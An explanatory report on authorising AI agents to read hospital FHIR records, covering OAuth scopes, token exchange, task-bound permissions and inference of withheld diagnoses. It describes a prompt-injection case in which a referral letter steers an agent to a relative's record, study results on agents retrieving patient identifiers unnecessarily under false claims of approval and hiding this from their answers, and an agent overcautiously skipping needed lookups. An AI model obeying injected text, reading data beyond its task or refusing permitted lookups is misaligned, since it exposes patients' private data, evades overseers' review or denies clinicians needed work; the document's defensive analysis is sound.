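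Her doctor then asks the agent what they decided at the last visit. The answer is in the clinic note, so the hospital adds `patient/DocumentReference.rs`. The note also mentions her HIV care and her buprenorphine, so the agent learns about both even though the server still withholds every Condition and MedicationRequest. Only details that the doctor left out of the note, such as the exact viral load, remain hidden.

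HL7's US guide recommends a narrower scope, `DocumentReference.rs?category=clinical-note`, but does not require servers to support it. That scope would make no difference here, because the document is a clinical note. A server that accepts other search parameters could limit the agent to notes from certain dates, but a scope covers whole resources, so it cannot remove a sentence from a note.

ONC requires certified systems to supply their own notes as machine-readable text and does not let them convert the text to PDF, so a language model can use the notes easily.

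Other resource types can repeat information too. A DiagnosticReport brings together the results of a test and often includes a written conclusion. If a hospital withholds laboratory observations but grants `patient/DiagnosticReport.rs`, a report may still reveal the viral load. HL7's sample server configuration includes a scope limited to laboratory reports, but the guide does not require one.

A hospital could deny its agent access to any notes, but the agent would then lack information that clinicians often record nowhere else, such as why they changed a treatment.

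## Whose authority does an AI agent use when it opens a record?

The records an agent can read depend on both its scope and the hospital's underlying permissions, which vary with who is asking. If an agent presents a doctor's token, the server applies the doctor's permissions, while an agent with its own account gets the permissions the hospital gave that account. An agent can also exchange the doctor's token for a narrower one that names both the doctor and the agent.

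| Arrangement | What the server can enforce | Whom the log names | What a compromised agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused user token | The user's permissions and the token's scopes | The user | Everything the token covers, which may include all the user's patients |
| Service account | The account's permissions and scopes | The agent | Everything the account covers, often for many patients |
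| Exchanged token | The user's permissions, narrower scopes and any special rules for the agent | The user and the agent | The narrower set of data until the token expires, or more if the agent still holds the user's token |

An attacker can compromise an agent by misleading the model with text or by stealing a token from the software around it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by people at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, forbids giving the model any access to credentials. A misled model can then make only the requests its tools allow and cannot reveal a token in an answer.

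### Reusing the user's token

Suppose that Patient 123's doctor uses a hospital application with an assistant built in:

1. The doctor signs in, and the application receives an access token.
2. The doctor types a question. The application sends the question and the token to the agent's software.
3. The model chooses a search. The software attaches the doctor's token and sends the search to the FHIR server.
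4. The server checks the request as if the doctor had made it.

*Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data*, from the FHIR server vendor Fire Arrow, recommends giving an assistant the same access as the user it works for. If a nurse can open only one department's records, an agent working for that nurse has the same limit, and the hospital needs no new rules. In the vendor's sample code, ordinary software also overwrites the patient identifier in every search, so the model cannot switch to another patient.

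Fire Arrow calls the resulting audit trail accurate because each request appears under the user's name. The trail does identify the person responsible, but the server cannot distinguish the doctor's own requests from the agent's. If Patient 123 later asks who read her clinic note, the log will show her doctor's name, even though the doctor may never have opened the note.

A compromised agent could reach whatever the token covers. With user-level scopes, that could include every patient the doctor may see. Fire Arrow limits the damage by having its agent software send only read requests. This limit is in the software, not the token, so someone who stole the doctor's token could still change the record if the token allows it.

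Registering the agent as a separate application, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend, recovers some of the missing information. The agent goes through the SMART launch and receives its own token for the doctor's session. That token can include the agent's client identifier, which the server can record next to the doctor's name. The hospital can also approve fewer scopes for the agent than for the main application.

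### Giving the agent its own account

Some agents work when no user is present. Fire Arrow gives three examples: scheduled jobs, analysis across many patients, and monitoring for critical laboratory results. For the monitoring agent, the sequence would be:

1. The hospital registers the agent and approves a system-level scope, such as `system/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`.
2. During the night, the agent's software proves its identity to the authorisation server and receives a token. Nobody signs in.
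3. The agent searches for new results across the hospital.

The server can enforce the scope and any limits on the account. In Fire Arrow's sample configuration, the account can search four resource types within one organisation and cannot write. Not every server accepts the search condition at system level.

The server cannot apply an individual user's permissions, because the request doesn't identify one. This does not matter for an overnight job, but it becomes a problem if the hospital uses the same account to answer staff questions. The agent's software then has to work out which answers each person may see, and a mistake could show a nurse results from a record the nurse has no permission to open.

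The log lists the agent, so an auditor can see that software read the viral load. The auditor needs the agent's own records to find out who, if anyone, asked for it. A compromised agent could use this account to read the laboratory results of every patient the account covers, including the viral loads of everyone the hospital treats for HIV.

### Exchanging the token for a narrower one

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way for a program to trade one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the receiving server cannot tell that another program is involved. Under delegation, the token also identifies the program acting for the user.

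An agent reviewing Patient 123's blood pressure could use delegation as follows:

1. The doctor signs in, and the hospital's application receives a token that covers the patient's whole record.
2. The agent's software sends the authorisation server the doctor's token, a token that identifies the agent, and a request for vital signs only.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies the hospital's policy. The doctor's token may contain a `may_act` field, which lists who is allowed to act for the doctor.
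4. The server issues a new token. The agent uses it to search for blood-pressure readings.

Decoded, the new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "doctor-45",
  "act": {"sub": "chart-agent"},
  "patient": "123",
  "scope": "patient/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs"
}
```

In the new token, the `sub` field identifies the doctor and the `act` field identifies the agent. The FHIR server can record both names and apply the doctor's permissions and the narrower scope. It can also add rules for the agent, such as a ban on reading psychotherapy notes that the doctor may open. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute, so a thief would have little time to use it.

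This protection is weaker if the agent keeps the doctor's original token. An exchange does not normally cancel that token, so an attacker who took over the agent's software could use the token directly or exchange it again for different data. A hospital can reduce this risk by having a separate gateway hold the doctor's token and perform the exchanges. Cancelling the doctor's token also does not necessarily cancel the new token issued to the agent.

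Access is harder to control when one agent passes work to another. The token can list both, with the earlier agent nested inside the `act` field, but Jones and colleagues tell servers to consider only the current agent when they decide on access and to treat earlier ones as information for the record. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say there are no common rules for preserving and checking such a list across several exchanges, and propose some in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. HL7 leaves the format of access tokens to each organisation, so a hospital would have to make sure that its FHIR server reads the `act` field.

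### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority without an attacker stealing a credential. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes an early case. A company ran a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a protected system directory, where it kept usage statistics. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite a file the customer had no permission to change.

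A hospital agent with a service account can fail in much the same way. If a nurse who may not open Patient 123's record asks the agent for the patient's latest viral load, the FHIR server receives a valid token from the agent and releases the result. The agent can prevent this by sending the nurse's token, or one obtained in exchange for it, because the server then applies the nurse's permissions.

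Neither helps much if the instruction comes from a document. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a record as text, and does not reliably distinguish the two. Many people can add text to a record. A patient can send a message through the hospital's website, and another clinic can send a referral letter. Fire Arrow warns that even a patient's name could contain an instruction.

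Suppose a referral letter in Patient 123's record includes an instruction to look up her sister's diagnoses too. A doctor would probably find this odd and ignore it. An agent might obey, and if it held the scope `user/*.rs`, it could open the sister's record with the doctor's authority. The token is valid, the scope covers the request and the doctor is allowed to see the record, so the server has no basis for refusing the request. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar warning from security experts that an outsider could use injected instructions to make a doctor's agent look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems.

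Hardy's solution was to attach permission to each thing a program is asked to use. The customer would give the compiler the output file's name together with permission to write to it, and the compiler would use only that permission for the output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have none to give. An exchanged token that covers only Patient 123's vital signs works on a similar principle. The agent cannot use it to open the sister's record, whatever instructions the letter contains, but it could still misuse the vital signs.

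### Why one approval at launch is not enough

Narrow tokens are easiest to arrange when the hospital knows in advance what the agent will do. Suppose the doctor opens an assistant to review Patient 123's blood pressure, and the hospital grants it access to vital signs. The doctor then asks whether one of the patient's tablets could be causing a cough, which requires access to prescriptions. Next, she asks it to book a follow-up visit, which requires permission to create an appointment.

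A SMART application requests its scopes when it starts, and refreshing a token can keep or reduce them but not add any. The developer can therefore have the assistant send the doctor back through the approval process whenever a question needs data outside those scopes, or have it request everything it might need at the start. The second option is much more convenient, but it gives the assistant access to all the patient's prescriptions and notes even while it is only checking her blood pressure.

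Better error messages could make gradual requests easier. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for a server to report which permission an application lacked, so that the application can request it when needed. But gradual requests also mean more approval screens, and people who already choose "select all" on one screen may not read the fifth carefully.

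The assistant's token, and any refresh token, can remain valid after the doctor has the answer. OAuth does not record the task for which the doctor approved access, so the authorisation server cannot detect when that task has ended.

### Tying permission to a task

A structured request can replace the scope string and describe a task more precisely. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell define the `authorization_details` field for this purpose in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*. They argue that scopes suit general permissions, such as reading a profile, but not specific ones, such as paying 45 euros to a particular merchant.

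One of their examples comes from the requirements of the Norwegian health system. A physical therapist wants to read a patient's entries in another institution's records. In simplified form, the request looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "patient_record",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "patient_identifier": "12345678901",
  "reason_for_request": "Clinical treatment",
  "requesting_entity": {
    "profession": "Physical therapist",
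    "organization": "Akuttmottak"
  }
}
```

"Akuttmottak" is Norwegian for an emergency department. The request includes who wants the data, where they work and why they want it, none of which is in a SMART scope. The authorisation server can use these facts to decide whether to grant access and how much data to release.

Conditions inside one such object apply together, which would have solved Schwertner's problem with separate scopes for patients and tests. The authorisation server must also reject any request containing a type or field it doesn't recognise, so that it doesn't silently ignore a limit.

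However, Lodderstedt and colleagues define a format and leave most of the content to whoever designs each interface. Hospitals would need to agree on the fields and their meanings before an agent could use the same request at all of them. The requesting system also supplies the stated reason. A server can check that "clinical treatment" is an acceptable reason, but not that an agent will use the data only for treatment.

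#### OAuth Mission

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, builds on this format. The proposal adds a "mission", a lasting record of a task that a person has approved. An agent that needed to review Patient 123's treatment might submit this:

```
{
  "goal": "Review Patient 123's blood-pressure treatment",
  "resources": ["https://ehr.example/fhir"],
  "constraints": ["Read vital signs and prescriptions only"],
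  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The process then has four steps:

1. The authorisation server works out which permissions the goal requires, here reading her vital signs and prescriptions.
2. The doctor sees and approves those permissions. Showing only the goal is not enough, because a reasonable goal could lead to excessive permissions.
3. The server records the mission. Every token for it refers to that record and carries the approved permissions or fewer.
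4. When the mission expires or someone cancels it, the server stops issuing and refreshing tokens. Existing tokens work until they expire, which in the draft's example takes five minutes.

If the doctor then wants the agent to read the clinic notes, the agent needs a new approval because it cannot widen the existing mission. McGuinness also recommends a separate mission for each task, and tokens that each work at only one server. The hospital's messaging system would then refuse a token the agent obtained for reading FHIR records.

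A mission can use the same format to list the MCP tools an agent may call, so a hospital could allow the tool that searches for observations but not the one that sends messages.

The draft does not include a check on whether each action serves the approved goal, and McGuinness leaves checks on individual actions to a separate layer of software. If the agent uses its access to prescriptions to look for signs of HIV treatment, the server allows the request because it matches the mission's permissions. The FHIR server also limits how precisely those permissions can be enforced. A server that supports only scopes will not apply conditions such as a date range.

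Different hospitals may also derive different permissions from the same goal. If an authorisation server uses a language model to derive them, the result may vary even within one hospital. Under the draft, such servers should disclose this and record the inputs.

The draft records who the agent works for and who approves the task. In a clinic, the doctor would usually be both, and the patient whose record is opened need not be involved. Permission Tickets, a draft SMART specification, instead start from a signed statement about whose data a recipient is allowed to have.

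#### Progress at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has not settled on an approach for agents. In May 2026, IESG's *WG Review* (2026) proposed a work programme for the IETF's OAuth group that included new mechanisms for agents acting on behalf of users, even across organisations. Minutes of a June meeting from the IETF (2026) include the question "Is it way too early?" and show the group sorting overlapping proposals.

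OAuth Mission and the drafts by Kasselman, Prasad and Zehavi are proposals, not standards. Among the other proposals, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines a separate protocol for agents. Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 framework, is still developing it, and it reached its eleventh revision in September. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) keeps the existing protocol and adds fields to its tokens for the agent's task, its limits and any human oversight it requires. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to translate its task into a list of permissions before it requests access, but do not specify how. That translation is the difficult part for a hospital, because the agent may not know which records matter until it has read some of them.

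### What current products can do

Products that connect to records already differ in whose authority they use. OpenAI's Epic connection uses the signed-in clinician's access, within limits that each hospital sets, so ChatGPT may be able to read clinical notes at one hospital but not at another.

athenahealth's connection to Claude starts from the patient. As with Syed's example of the weight tracker, Patient 123's own permissions would not keep her HIV diagnosis from an agent she connected, so only the scopes could.

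Amazon's agents for health systems answer telephone calls. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that since November 2026 the agents have been able to handle several requests in one call without staff. An Amazon executive said up to 60 percent of patients' calls concern routine matters such as appointments, refills and access to the hospital's website. The product also includes tools to verify patients and manage appointments.

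A caller does not normally sign in to the record system, so an agent answering the phone may have no user token to reuse. It would then need its own authority, at least to find the caller's record and check their identity. Booking a visit also requires permission to change data. If an agent with a service account mistook a caller for Patient 123, the FHIR server would receive only ordinary requests from an approved program.

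Patients may also use agents of their own. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, expects patients' agents to start scheduling appointments and says that health systems must either block them or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). If a patient gives an agent the password to a hospital's website, the hospital may not be able to tell the agent from the patient. OAuth was meant to solve this problem of shared passwords.

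### Agents that hospitals have not approved

Hospitals can control an agent's permissions only if they know about it. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 people responsible for security and AI strategy in health care, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from IT departments. That figure is a share of respondents, not of deployments, and it covers simpler AI tools as well as agents. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells digital security products and so has an interest in the result. The survey also found agents in regular use at 28% of organisations and in trials at another 44%, so unapproved use could spread quickly.

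Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests giving agents credentials that allow one task for a limited time. His approach resembles the idea behind OAuth Mission, but it works only for agents that need the hospital's credentials to reach the data.

In 2024, Otter's automated note-taker joined an online meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The note-taker got the information from the conversation without opening a record, so no restriction on FHIR access would have stopped it.

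## Does an agent read only what its task needs?

Patient 123's doctor is allowed to open her whole record, and an agent that uses the doctor's authority may be able to do the same, even when its task requires only part of the record. To find out if one of her tablets could be causing a cough, for example, the agent needs her prescriptions but not her home address. A FHIR server checks only whether a request is permitted. Scopes leave out the purpose of a task, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, so the server cannot tell whether the agent needs the data it requests.

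### Why HIPAA does not test each request

Hospitals apply HIPAA's minimum necessary standard mainly through general policies, rather than by testing the need for each use. In its guidance *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the US health department (HHS) tells hospitals to decide which groups of staff need access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. Hospitals can follow a standard protocol for routine disclosures but must review unusual ones individually. For uses within the hospital, HHS says that "case-by-case review of each use is not required".

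According to HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery*, the exemption for treatment covers disclosures from one provider to another, but not a hospital's own use of its records. This makes little difference in practice, because a hospital's policy may still give doctors and nurses entire records for treatment. The regulation, as published in eCFR, forbids using an entire record without a specific justification, but the hospital can put that justification in its policy.

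An agent could therefore read everything about Patient 123 to answer a question about one tablet, without necessarily breaching the standard. A hospital may set a stricter rule that allows agents to retrieve only what the task requires.

### Retrievals that never reach the answer

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested five language models against this stricter rule. They generated 100 synthetic patient records and gave each agent three tools. One returned identifiers, including the patient's name, date of birth, address and social security number. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. Five of the nine tasks were clinical questions, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, which the researchers judged answerable without identifiers. The other four, such as confirming a date of birth, required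 them.

The researchers invented the identifiers so that they could be traced. Whenever an agent called the identifier tool for a clinical question, the researchers searched its final answer for those identifiers. If none appeared, they counted the trial as silent access, because someone who read only the answer would not know that the agent had retrieved them.

The agents worked under four sets of written instructions. One encouraged them to gather everything, one contained no restriction, one allowed access to identifiers only when strictly necessary, and one was a formal policy modelled on the minimum necessary standard. The researchers also framed the requests in seven ways, one plain and six with added pressure, such as a claim of authority, urgency or prior approval. They ran 22,000 trials for each combination of model and wording. They used five wordings for three of the models and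 one for the other two, for a total of 374,000 trials.

The table gives the results for the clinical questions, leaving out the instructions that encouraged agents to gather everything.

| Model | Unnecessary retrieval of identifiers | Silent access |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

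When the instructions encouraged it to gather everything, GPT-5.5 retrieved identifiers unnecessarily in 20.9% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

The averages for the first three models are much higher than they would be for plain requests, because six of the seven framings added pressure. These models retrieved identifiers unnecessarily in 0.3 to 1.3% of trials with a plain request, and in 43 to 76% with a false claim of prior approval.

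Stricter instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Under the formal policy, silent access fell to 2.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.1% for GPT-OSS-120b and 6.2% for Qwen3.6-Plus. All of these cases came from trials in which the user tried to override the policy or claimed to have approval. A reviewer who saw only the final answers would have missed 48% to 93% of the remaining unnecessary retrievals, depending on the model.

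Restrictions can also make an agent too cautious. When its instructions allowed access to identifiers only if strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the retrievals it needed. A hospital that counted only unnecessary retrievals would give this agent a perfect score, even though it sometimes failed to look up a date of birth when that was the whole task.

The extra retrievals had no clear benefit. Another language model graded the clinical answers on a four-point scale, and agents that had retrieved identifiers scored about the same as the rest. Agreement with a second grader was only fair, so a small benefit is possible. In PhysicianBench, by contrast, Liu and colleagues suspected that deeper searching improved the results. But those agents were searching for clinical facts, not identifiers such as passport numbers, which don't help with clinical tasks such as staging kidney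 disease.

In their reasoning, the agents often cited the user's instructions or a decision to collect all the information before answering. A model's reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted, but this suggests that a hospital should be careful about telling an agent to be thorough.

Lee and colleagues worked in a simplified setting where the tools answered every request, whereas a hospital's server would refuse some. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which tasks required identifiers. They ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only once each, and the models' reasoning settings differed, so the table is not a reliable ranking. They did not test instructions hidden in documents, such as the referral letter that could send an agent to the record of Patient 123's sister.

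### Ordinary requests can also lead to extra reading

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found much more unnecessary reading, without any pressure from the user. It tested seven models in eight areas, including health care and banking, with six tools in each. For example, a request for the date of a patient's next appointment might lead an agent to fetch her medicines or laboratory results too. All seven models called more tools than the request required, averaging about 0.7 extra calls per request. They stayed close to the minimum when a request was precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague.

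DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely fetched identifiers after a plain request in the first experiment, but it was the worst of the seven models in the second, calling 2.4 times as many tools as it needed. The difference is probably due to the kind of data available. Lee and colleagues had labelled their identifier tool as restricted, and names have little to do with kidney disease. In OverAct, half of the extra calls were for information closely related to the request. Similarly, an agent reviewing Patient 123's blood pressure is more likely to fetch her other diagnoses than her passport number. The question OpenAI suggests for clinicians, about what has changed since the last visit, is also vague.

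Zhang and colleagues used a strict standard that counted a call as excessive unless the user's literal words required it, so some excessive calls could have been useful. But when people judged a sample of 340 of these calls, they considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. For vague requests, the figures were 64% and 16%.

### Checking each call before it runs

If written instructions are not enough, a hospital can have separate software check each call before it runs. Lee and colleagues tried this on 5,188 calls to the identifier tool that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the formal policy. Of these calls, 1,356 came from the clinical questions, and all 1,356 were unnecessary.

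The study compared three checks on calls proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek reviewed its own proposals in the first check, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them in the second. Both models saw the request, the policy and the proposed call, but not the patient's identifiers. The third check was a fixed rule that allowed the call for the four tasks that required identifiers and blocked it for the other five.

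| Check | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Fixed rule by task type | 0% | 0% |

Without a check, silent access occurred in 3.7% of the trials with clinical questions. All three checks reduced it to almost nothing.

These results are a best case. The fixed rule could not make a mistake because the researchers counted mistakes using the same labels the rule used. They also gave both models the criterion behind those labels.

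Zhang and colleagues tested a check without that advantage. The agent had to justify each planned call from the user's words, then remove any call it could not justify. On imprecise requests, this reduced unnecessary access to personal data by 43%, but the agents called only 89% of the necessary tools, down from 94%. Most of the reduction came from the removal step. When agents only had to write justifications, they accessed slightly more data than before, apparently because they could find a reason for almost anything.

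### Issuing a narrower token for each task

The fixed rule needs only the type of task, so a hospital can apply it when it issues the token and does not need a language model to judge each call. For Patient 123, the authorisation server might use these two entries:

| Task | Scopes in the token |
|---|---|
| Review blood-pressure treatment | `patient/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs` `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` |
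| Confirm her telephone number | `patient/Patient.r` |

The second token does not need permission to search, because the launch context already gives the agent the patient's identifier. With the first token, the agent cannot fetch the Patient resource, which holds her name, address and telephone number. A false claim of approval might persuade the model to try, but the server would refuse. This protection works only if the hospital's software chooses the task type, for example from the button the doctor clicks, because the same false claim might persuade an agent to choose the wrong one. The agent must also not hold a broader token that it could use instead, which token exchange does not prevent.

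The Patient resource is harder to leave out when a clinical task needs part of it. Cardiovascular risk calculators normally require a patient's age and sex, which FHIR stores in the same resource as the name and address. Since a scope covers whole resources, the agent receives all of these details or none. The hospital's own software could avoid this by reading the resource, working out the patient's age and passing only that and the patient's sex to the agent.

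Even without access to the Patient resource, the agent may learn her name. Clinicians often write names in notes, and an agent whose token covers the clinic note can read any name in it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their clean division between identifiers and clinical data does not hold for free text. FHIR also lets a reference to a patient include a display name, so a server may send her name with a blood-pressure reading. The hospital would have to remove names from both places before it could rely on the narrower token to hide them.

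Tokens also have to match the task closely. Zhang and colleagues listed the permitted tools in the agents' instructions. When the list contained exactly the tools the task required, the agents made almost no extra calls and still called 95% of the necessary tools. When they added unnecessary tools to the list, extra calls rose roughly in proportion. SMART scopes often cannot match a task this exactly. For example, the token for reviewing Patient 123's treatment still covers all her prescriptions.

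For some tasks there is no single narrowest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft's system and 3% on Google's, at least two different sets of permissions were sufficient and could not be narrowed further. Xu generated the tasks from the services' structure, so these figures do not show how often a working agent would face the problem.

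The same problem can occur in FHIR. An agent could read the drug-use questionnaire with either the survey scope or the social-history scope. The survey scope might also release a depression questionnaire, while the social-history scope might also release the patient's occupation. Which scope is narrower depends on what the patient most wants to keep private. Xu recommends showing such alternatives to the person who approves the access.

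Someone also has to decide which scopes each task needs. A hospital could do this by hand for a few dozen routine tasks, but researchers have tried to automate it. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025) describes an authorisation server that uses a language model to compare the requested scopes with the agent's task, then issues a token with only the scopes the task needs. The approach showed promise but had limits, particularly as tasks required more scopes. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on a language model to confine an agent, because it cannot provide rigorous guarantees. According to Xu, their system instead calculates a small set of permissions from the way broader OAuth scopes contain narrower ones.

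### When nobody knows the task in advance

A doctor can ask an agent almost anything, so the hospital cannot prepare a token for every question. Asking the doctor to approve each new type of data would be safer but tedious. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that learns from a person's past decisions and predicts whether they would approve the next request.

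In the study, 205 people in the United States trained an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, finance, health and other purposes. For each type of data, they could share or refuse it either permanently or just once, in which case the assistant would ask again next time. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need.

The prediction system used two models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, received the participant's earlier decisions, age group, education, sex, and attitudes to AI and privacy. A second model identified people who had made similar decisions and passed its most confident predictions to o3-mini. The researchers trained and tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants.

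It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Approving everything would have been right 69% of the time, because participants chose to share the data that often. Without any earlier decisions from the participant, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than approving everything. With decisions from one to four earlier questions, it rose to 77.7%.

The system also approved 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it acted only on its most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests, and the user would have to decide the rest. The test may also have been easier than real use, because Wu and colleagues counted only permanent decisions and left out those where participants wanted the assistant to ask again.

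Accuracy for health and fitness was 87.1%, a little above average. However, the tools in that category were for tasks such as exercise tracking, diet and hospital bookings, and none gave access to a full clinical record.

The system predicts what a person will allow, which may be more than the task needs. When participants mistakenly believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those decisions would repeat the mistake. In a hospital, it would usually learn from the doctor's decisions, although the data is about the patient. If Patient 123's doctor routinely approves access to clinical notes, the system will probably approve it too, even if the question doesn't require them or Patient 123 would have refused.

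## Can an agent infer the information a scope withholds?

The token for reviewing Patient 123's blood-pressure treatment covers her vital signs and prescriptions. The server rejects requests for her diagnoses or laboratory results. But the agent can still read that she takes an antiretroviral, from which a language model can infer that she may have HIV.

An informed reader of a patient's record may be able to work out what the patient wanted to hide. This problem arose before AI agents, in work on data segmentation, which means withholding selected parts of a record, such as HIV or substance-use data, while sharing the rest. *Decision Support for Data Segmentation (DS2)* (French, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2014) calls it the "inferencing problem".

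### Which facts give a diagnosis away

Chan, Lam and Mitchell (2013), in *Understanding the Challenges with Medical Data Segmentation for Privacy*, describe segmentation as the work of two functions. A predicate checks whether a record contains anything that a privacy policy protects, and answers true or false. A reducer removes the protected items. If σ is the record, π is the policy and S(π, σ) is the part of the record that the policy protects, the reducer R has to satisfy this condition:

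```
R(σ) ∩ S(π, σ) = ∅
```

Nothing protected remains after reduction. Reducers for different policies can run in any order, so removing HIV data and then mental-health data gives the same result as the reverse.

A SMART scope works like a crude reducer, selecting data by resource type or category instead of by clinical topic. The blood-pressure token withholds all of Patient 123's diagnoses, including hypertension, but none of her prescriptions.

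The simplest reducer based on subject deletes every code on a list, such as all the codes for HIV. To explain why this leaves clues, Chan and colleagues add medical knowledge to the model. They link each disease to the findings it can cause (symptoms, signs and test results) and to the treatments doctors use for it. For a finding m, causes(m) is the set of diseases that can cause it. If S now stands for everything sensitive, their rule is:

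```
If causes(m) ⊆ S, then m ∈ S
```

If only sensitive diseases can cause a finding, the finding is sensitive too, and the reducer must also remove it. Patient 123's HIV viral load is an example, because only an HIV infection puts HIV in the blood.

Drugs can give a diagnosis away in the same manner if they treat only sensitive conditions. Most have several uses, as these examples from Chan and colleagues show:

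| Drug | Main uses | What a prescription suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, autism | Usually a mental health condition |
| Citalopram | Depression, hot flushes | Probably depression |
| Topiramate | Epilepsy, migraine | Little by itself, but possibly bulimia if the patient also has cognitive behavioural therapy |
| Aspirin | Pain, fever, preventing blood clots | Very little |

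Patient 123's antiretroviral is closer to risperidone, and her buprenorphine is closer to citalopram. EU lawmakers have recognised the problem. Their health data regulation, as quoted in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, lists "data on specific medication which could reveal other sensitive issues" among the things people may want to withhold.

The rule does not count a finding as sensitive if it has any harmless cause, even if most people with the finding have the sensitive disease. It also misses combinations of findings that each have a harmless cause but together can point to one disease.

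Chan and colleagues wrote a program to find such combinations. It picked terms from a record, searched medical literature for documents that mentioned them together, and ranked the diseases in those documents. It then tried other combinations until the top few diseases stopped changing. For toxoplasmosis, weight loss and cervical cancer, the program found six articles suggesting AIDS. None of the three is specific to AIDS, and perhaps a third of the world's population carries the toxoplasmosis parasite. When the researchers added rotavirus, a common cause of diarrhoea, and searched Google, three of the top five results had AIDS in the title. Medical experts also inferred AIDS from the four terms before they knew the answer.

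The method could also fail. The researchers chose the terms "hallucination", "genetics" and "paranoia" to suggest schizophrenia, but these led mostly to Alzheimer's disease. All of these demonstrations used selected terms rather than patients' records, so they do not give a success rate.

Chan and colleagues discuss several defences but do not measure any. A hospital could remove more clues, add random noise, or make a harmless explanation more plausible, such as by adding a history of hot flushes as another possible reason for a citalopram prescription. Adding that history to a medical record is acceptable only if the patient really had hot flushes, because doctors will rely on the entry.

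### How much one clue reveals

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a diagnosis after a new clue. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 0.4% of a hospital's patients have HIV and that 60% of them take a certain antiretroviral. Another 0.2% of the patients without HIV take it too, because doctors also prescribe some antiretrovirals to prevent infection. If the agent knows only that Patient 123 takes the drug, the probability that she has HIV is:

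```
P(HIV | drug) = (0.004 × 0.6) / (0.004 × 0.6 + 0.996 × 0.002) ≈ 0.55
```

Of 100,000 patients, 400 have HIV, and 240 of those take the drug. About 199 of the other 99,600 also take it. So about 439 patients take the drug, and 55% of them have HIV.

The drug is 300 times as common among patients with HIV as among other patients, a likelihood ratio of 300. Because so few patients have HIV, an agent that reported HIV as a fact whenever it saw this drug would still be wrong about 45% of the time.

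Now suppose the agent finds a second clue with a likelihood ratio of 50, such as a medicine for an infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. Likelihood ratios multiply the odds:

```
Before any clue:         1 to 249             (0.4%)
After the first clue:    300/249 ≈ 1.2 to 1   (55%)
After the second clue:   1.2 × 50 ≈ 60 to 1   (98%)
```

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent. Among patients with HIV, those who take the first drug must be no more likely than the rest to take the second, and the same must be true among patients without HIV. Real clues are often related. If doctors nearly always prescribe two drugs together, the second adds almost no information, and multiplying the ratios would make the agent far too confident.

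A drug with several common uses reveals less. Suppose 1% of patients are dependent on opioids, 20% of those patients take buprenorphine, and 0.5% of the others take it for pain. The probability that a patient on buprenorphine is dependent on opioids is then about 29%.

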